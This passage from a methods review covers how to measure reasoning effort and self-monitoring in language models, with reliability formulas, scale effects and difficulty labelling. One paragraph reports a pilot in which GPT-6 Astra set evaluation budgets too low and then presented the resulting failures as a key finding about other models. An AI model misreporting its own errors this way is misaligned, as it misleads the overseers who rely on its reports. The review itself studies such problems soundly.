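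Flat effort is also safe if every question gets plenty. The last row of the table has the same 88 right answers as the first, with a little more than twice the tokens. A user who cares much more about mistakes than about token use might reasonably accept that and ignore effort scaling. This is harder on long tasks, where nobody knows in advance how much effort is enough.

### Work without a clear finishing point

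All of these experiments used questions with a definite answer. Much of the work people want to delegate to models doesn't have one, so the model has to judge for itself whether a draft is good enough.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's work and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) covers six recent models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, and none of them met that standard.

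*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra had misjudged how much effort the task needed, and it didn't recognise that its own mistake had caused the failures.

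This is one case at a single organisation, but similar mistakes would seriously hinder the kind of control that Cao and colleagues built. Their program retries only when the ratings indicate the answer may be wrong. If a model mistakes a flawed result for a discovery, it will probably rate that result highly, and the program will stop after the first attempt, however large the budget.

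## How reliable the two measurements are

Several of the results so far would change if one or two answers had come out differently. Researchers can check how stable a measurement is by repeating the test, by comparing results from one half of the questions with results from the other, or by asking for the same thing in a different format. A test can do very well on the first two checks and still fail the third.

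### Running the same test again

A model often produces different text when it runs the same prompt twice at a temperature of zero, even though it always picks the most probable token at that setting. *RCCM* (2026) reports 960 new answers to prompts the researchers had already run, with the temperature at zero and the same software. Of these, 882 matched the original answer in correctness, but only 230 had exactly the same text. Correctness was therefore fairly stable, but token counts would have come from different text about three quarters of the time.

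Small differences between averages also vary from run to run. *Scientific Agents* (2026) measured how much a specialised prompt improved accuracy on the same 280 questions in three runs. The differences were +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 percentage points, so a single run could have suggested a gain of almost two points or none.

Arthur estimated that the correlation between average token count and human response time stabilizes after 8 runs for DeepSeek-R1, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 19 for GPT-OSS-20B. The figure for R1 is probably too low because Arthur ran R1 only 10 times. Any two sets of 8 runs drawn from those 10 share at least 6, so their results are bound to be similar.

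### Half against half

For split-half reliability, researchers score each model on one half of a test and again on the other half, then correlate the two sets of scores. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so they estimate the reliability of the full test with the Spearman–Brown formula:

full reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.51 between two halves of the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.68 for the whole battery. With only 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.78. The halves contained different tasks, so a modest correlation could mean that the scores are noisy or that the tasks measure different abilities. Cacioli favours the second explanation, because people's self-monitoring also varies somewhat from one domain to another. But some of the battery's scores depend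 on a few mistakes, so noise could be much of the reason the correlation isn't higher.

### The same question in another format

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each model answered 300 items 30 times, always in a new conversation. The main scores described five traits, including verbosity and guardedness.

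The questionnaire scores were very reliable by the usual standards. Scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more, and split-half reliability was between 0.927 and 0.995. But when Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire (average correlation −0.067). The questionnaire scores also had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' actual responses.

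A confidence rating is also a self-report, and it could be just as repeatable without being informative, although this test didn't examine whether models can judge their answers. For example, a model that rates every answer at 95% has perfectly stable ratings, but they don't help distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

### Why new models are a different matter

Contreras points out that the agreement between runs applies to these 25 models and doesn't show that the traits would hold up in a new sample. One reason is that reliability depends on how much the models differ:

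reliability = variance between models / (variance between models + variance of the noise)

Suppose the true scores of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test's noise has a standard deviation of 3. Reliability is 100 / 109, or about 0.92. If someone uses the same test to compare several leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, reliability drops to 9 / 18, or 0.5, although the test is just as noisy.

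The traits themselves can also depend on which models are in the sample. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the pattern of answers that defined verbosity had a similarity of only 0.61 to the original, where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often extract something close to the number of parameters. Two tests of self-monitoring could therefore agree across a mixture of small and large models just because larger models score higher on both. Comparing models of similar size avoids this, but their scores vary less, which makes the scores less reliable.

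### How noise weakens a correlation

If the errors in two measurements are unrelated, noise pulls the correlation between them towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measurements have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would usually miss a fairly strong relationship. This is one more reason not to read much into the weak correlation between withdrawing answers and answering directly in Cacioli's battery.

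Researchers can invert the formula to estimate the true correlation. For verbosity, Contreras observed a correlation of 0.40 between the questionnaire and human ratings, which the correction raised to 0.71. But the interval for the 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and the correction widens the interval as it raises the estimate, so it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. For guardedness, where the human ratings were the most reliable, the correction only changed the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18.

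If the two measurements share random errors, the correlation between them can look too strong. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of ordinary test questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy on one benchmark fell by only 2.1 points on average, but on the worst-affected tenth of the questions it fell by 26.2 points, after a correction for chance. The researchers also checked whether accuracy changed most on questions where the models had been uncertain to begin with. The correlation was as high as 0.66 when they used the same answers for both measurements, and about 0.21 when they used separate answers.

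### Ten mistakes are not enough

Self-monitoring gets harder to measure as models improve, because every measure of sensitivity compares right answers with wrong ones, and better models give fewer wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. If it withdraws 5 of its 10 wrong answers (50%) and 9 of its 90 right ones (10%), its withdraw delta is 40 points.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
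|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withdrawn | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| Right answers withdrawn | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| Withdraw delta | 40 points | 12 to 67 points |

The interval for the delta runs from below Cacioli's cut-off for selective sensitivity to far above the best average in the battery. The interval for AUROC is also wide. With 10 wrong and 90 right answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has an interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

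With ten times as many questions and the same rates, the interval for the delta would shrink to about 30 to 50 points. An interval that narrow requires 1,000 questions at 90% accuracy but 10,000 at 99%, which is about 100 mistakes in either case. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on *Humanity's First Exam*, or about 12 mistakes per pass through the 544 questions.

Harder questions produce more mistakes, but they also tend to lower AUROC, so Servajean and Servajean correct for performance on the task. Running the same questions repeatedly also helps by providing more data, although ten attempts at one question provide less information than one attempt at each of ten questions.

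### What the rating scale does

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100* (earlier titled *Rescaling confidence*), tested whether the choice of scale affects confidence ratings. They gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions, and varied the range in which the models rated their confidence. Some comparisons also included a seventh model.

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and the top three values made up 78 to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68.4% of its answers 100. About 79% of those answers were right, and the ratings don't distinguish them from the wrong ones.

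A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results for every model. The table shows the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ for five of them:

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

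These five models rank in the same order on every scale, but comparing Scout's result on the 0–20 scale with Maverick's on the 0–100 scale would reverse their order.

Models still favour round numbers when the scale has an unusual range. On a scale of 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 76.8% of the time, compared with about 20% if it had used all the values equally. Changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 lowered the ratio slightly for all six models. Dai and Wang suggest that the models favour certain numbers because those numbers are common in their training data.

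Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from how confidence relates to correctness, which is the mistake Cacioli warned about for open questions, so a meta-d′/d′ ratio of 0.95 doesn't show that a model uses 95% of the evidence. They also count a rating as high only if it is above a fixed fraction of the scale, either 90% or 95%. Only a 5 passes either cut-off on the 0–5 scale, while anything from 91 up passes the lower one on the 0–100 scale. Some of the apparent effect of the scale may therefore come from where the cut-off falls. AUROC would be a safer comparison because it needs no cut-off.

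On the 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2's calibration error on the general knowledge questions ranged from 0.051 to 0.102 depending on how the researchers grouped the ratings, even though the answers and ratings were identical. On the 0–20 scale, it stayed between 0.048 and 0.058.

### Which questions are hard?

Measuring effort scaling also requires a difficulty label for every question, and errors in those labels distort the result as much as errors in the token counts.

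Labels based on human performance work well for some questions and badly for others. After adjusting for length, the share of people who got each of Arthur's items right correlated at 0.67 with the share of models that did. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the pattern was roughly reversed.

Using a model's own failures to label questions as hard avoids that problem, but it can make effort appear to scale with difficulty when it doesn't. For example, a set of questions might all be equally hard, with a 50% chance of success on each, and the model might write 5,000 tokens when it succeeds and 6,000 when it fails. If a researcher runs each question once and labels the failures "hard", the hard questions will appear to get 20% more tokens than the easy ones. If the labels came from a separate set of runs, both groups would average 5,500 tokens.

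Measuring difficulty by other models' failures also avoids the circularity, but the result depends on which models tried each question. If half of a group of weak models fail one question, and half of a group of strong models fail another, the failure rates are equal but the second question is harder. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates question difficulty and model ability together, using the formula from educational testing introduced earlier. For most benchmarks, it uses 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters and up to 32 attempts per question. For agent tasks, it uses published results from 15 to 66 models.

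The formula helps less when every model attempts every question equally often, because its basic form then puts the questions in the same order as their raw failure rates and changes only the spacing between them. That change in spacing still affects a slope.

Sun and colleagues mainly argue that a benchmark score is an average that depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose model A answers 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly, and model B answers 93% and 55%. If 90% of the questions are easy, A scores higher, 89.5% to 89.2%. If half are easy, B scores higher, 74% to 67.5%. Average token use depends on the mix in the same way.

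They placed each benchmark's questions on a difficulty scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and looked for gaps with no questions. In 8 of 25 benchmarks, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale. The 30 problems of AIME 2024 left five gaps that together covered half the scale. If a model's effort peaked and fell within one of those gaps, the benchmark wouldn't show it.

Sun and colleagues also measured how far each benchmark is from an even spread of difficulty. They defend an even spread as the neutral choice when nobody knows which difficulties matter, but it isn't fully neutral, because stretching one part of the difficulty scale would change what counts as even. The gaps in difficulty also depend on the scale, but they are still a good reason not to draw a smooth curve through a few clusters of questions.

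### What a token count leaves out

When a provider hides the reasoning trace, researchers have to check that the reported token count includes it. In one set of tests in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), reasoning made up 1.14 million of Qwen's 1.33 million output tokens, so a count without it would have been about one-seventh of the true total. The researchers couldn't establish whether their older DeepSeek counts included reasoning, so they declined to compare the two models' efficiency. Settings can also be misleading. In *Scientific Agents*, a provider kept returning reasoning tokens when the researchers had asked for "minimal" thinking.

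Differences in how models split text into tokens don't affect a logarithmic slope if the ratio between their token counts is constant, but that ratio can depend on the content. One model may split a 12-digit number into 12 tokens and another into 4, while both split ordinary words the same way. The first model will then seem to use more effort on arithmetic.

Adjusting for item length, as Arthur did, can make a large difference. Given Arthur's correlation of 0.67 between length and human response time, suppose that length and tokens correlated at 0.5, and so did tokens and response time. Adjusting for length would then reduce the last correlation to

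(0.5 − 0.67 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.67²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.26

However, if some items are longer because they contain more to reason about, the adjustment removes real effort scaling along with the reading time.

Token limits flatten the slope. Suppose a model needs 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens at three levels of difficulty, a slope of 2. With a limit of 16,000, the last count becomes 16,000 and the slope falls to 1.5. Dropping the runs that hit the limit doesn't solve this, because it leaves only the shortest runs on the hardest questions. A limit can also affect accuracy. In *RCCM*, Phi did better with a concise prompt than with a full one in both repeats with a 2,048-token limit, but the gain was no longer statistically significant with a 4,096-token limit.

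Finally, a few extremely long answers can dominate an average. Wani and colleagues excluded one comparison because Grok 4.20 produced 870,000 output tokens without reasoning and 48,000 with it. The model had probably got stuck. Using medians or taking logarithms of the token counts reduces the effect of such answers.

### Measuring effort inside the model

Every token takes roughly the same amount of computation, but some tokens may need it more than others. Two proposed measures are intended to capture this difference from a model's internal activity, so researchers need access to the model itself to use them.

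Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, compare the full model's prediction of the next token with that of a small shortcut attached to it. If the shortcut predicts nearly the same thing, the full model's extra computation made little difference. The measure is

divergence = Σ p(token) × log₂(p(token) / s(token))

where p is the full model's probability, s is the shortcut's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. With two possible tokens, if the full model gives 90% and 10% and the shortcut gives 50% and 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the shortcut gives 85% and 15%, it is only 0.02.

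In MiMo-7B, a small open-weight model, average divergence per token rose with the difficulty level of MATH problems, but only weakly. The correlation was 0.18 on the supplied solutions and, after adjusting for how predictable the text was, 0.20 on solutions the model wrote itself. Difficulty therefore explained about 3 to 4% of the variation in divergence. Right answers tended to have lower divergence than wrong ones, but an earlier measure from the same line of research gave the opposite result in a different model, so it is unclear what a high value indicates about the quality of the reasoning. The result also depends on the shortcut, since a powerful enough shortcut would bring the divergence close to zero.

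Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, look at how early a model settles on its next token. A model processes text through a stack of layers. HyperLens takes the internal state at one layer, sends it straight through the last few layers and reads off the probability of the leading candidates. Doing this for each of the later layers gives a curve of rising confidence, and the measure of effort is the area above it:

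effort = Σ (1 − confidence at each layer)

If confidence over four layers is 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, effort is 0.7. If it is 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, effort is 1.8.

Lu and colleagues tested eight models on four pairs of easy and hard datasets, and the hard one nearly always had the larger area. For Qwen2.5-7B on programming, the area was 1.78 for the easy dataset and 3.05 for the hard one. These gaps are probably exaggerated, because for each model they chose the number of final layers that made the gap largest. Without any final layers, which removes that choice, the hard dataset still usually had the larger area, but the gaps were smaller. The datasets also differ in more than difficulty. The easy programming tasks ask for short snippets and the hard ones for whole programs, and some kinds of text may be less predictable regardless of difficulty.

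Both measures are averages per token, so finding a model's total effort also requires the token count. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on worked examples, its effort per token rose in maths and programming, but its answers became so short that its total effort fell sharply.

### What a sound study should report

| | Effort scaling | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Slope and correlation, with intervals and the unit of difficulty | Calibration and sensitivity separately, with accuracy on the same questions |
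| Amount of data | Numbers of models, tasks and questions, and runs per question | The same, plus the number of wrong answers for each model |
| Repeatability | How much token counts and the slope vary between runs | How much ratings or choices, and correctness, vary between runs |
| Difficulty | Where the labels come from, whether they use separate runs, and any gaps in the range | Results within each task or difficulty level as well as overall |
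| Format | Prompt length, the effort setting, and results with a second way of presenting the task | The exact scale or choices, how often the model used each, and results with a second format |
| Known distortions | Whether counts include hidden reasoning, and the share of runs that hit a limit | The penalty for mistakes, the grading error rate, and how calibration error depends on the grouping |
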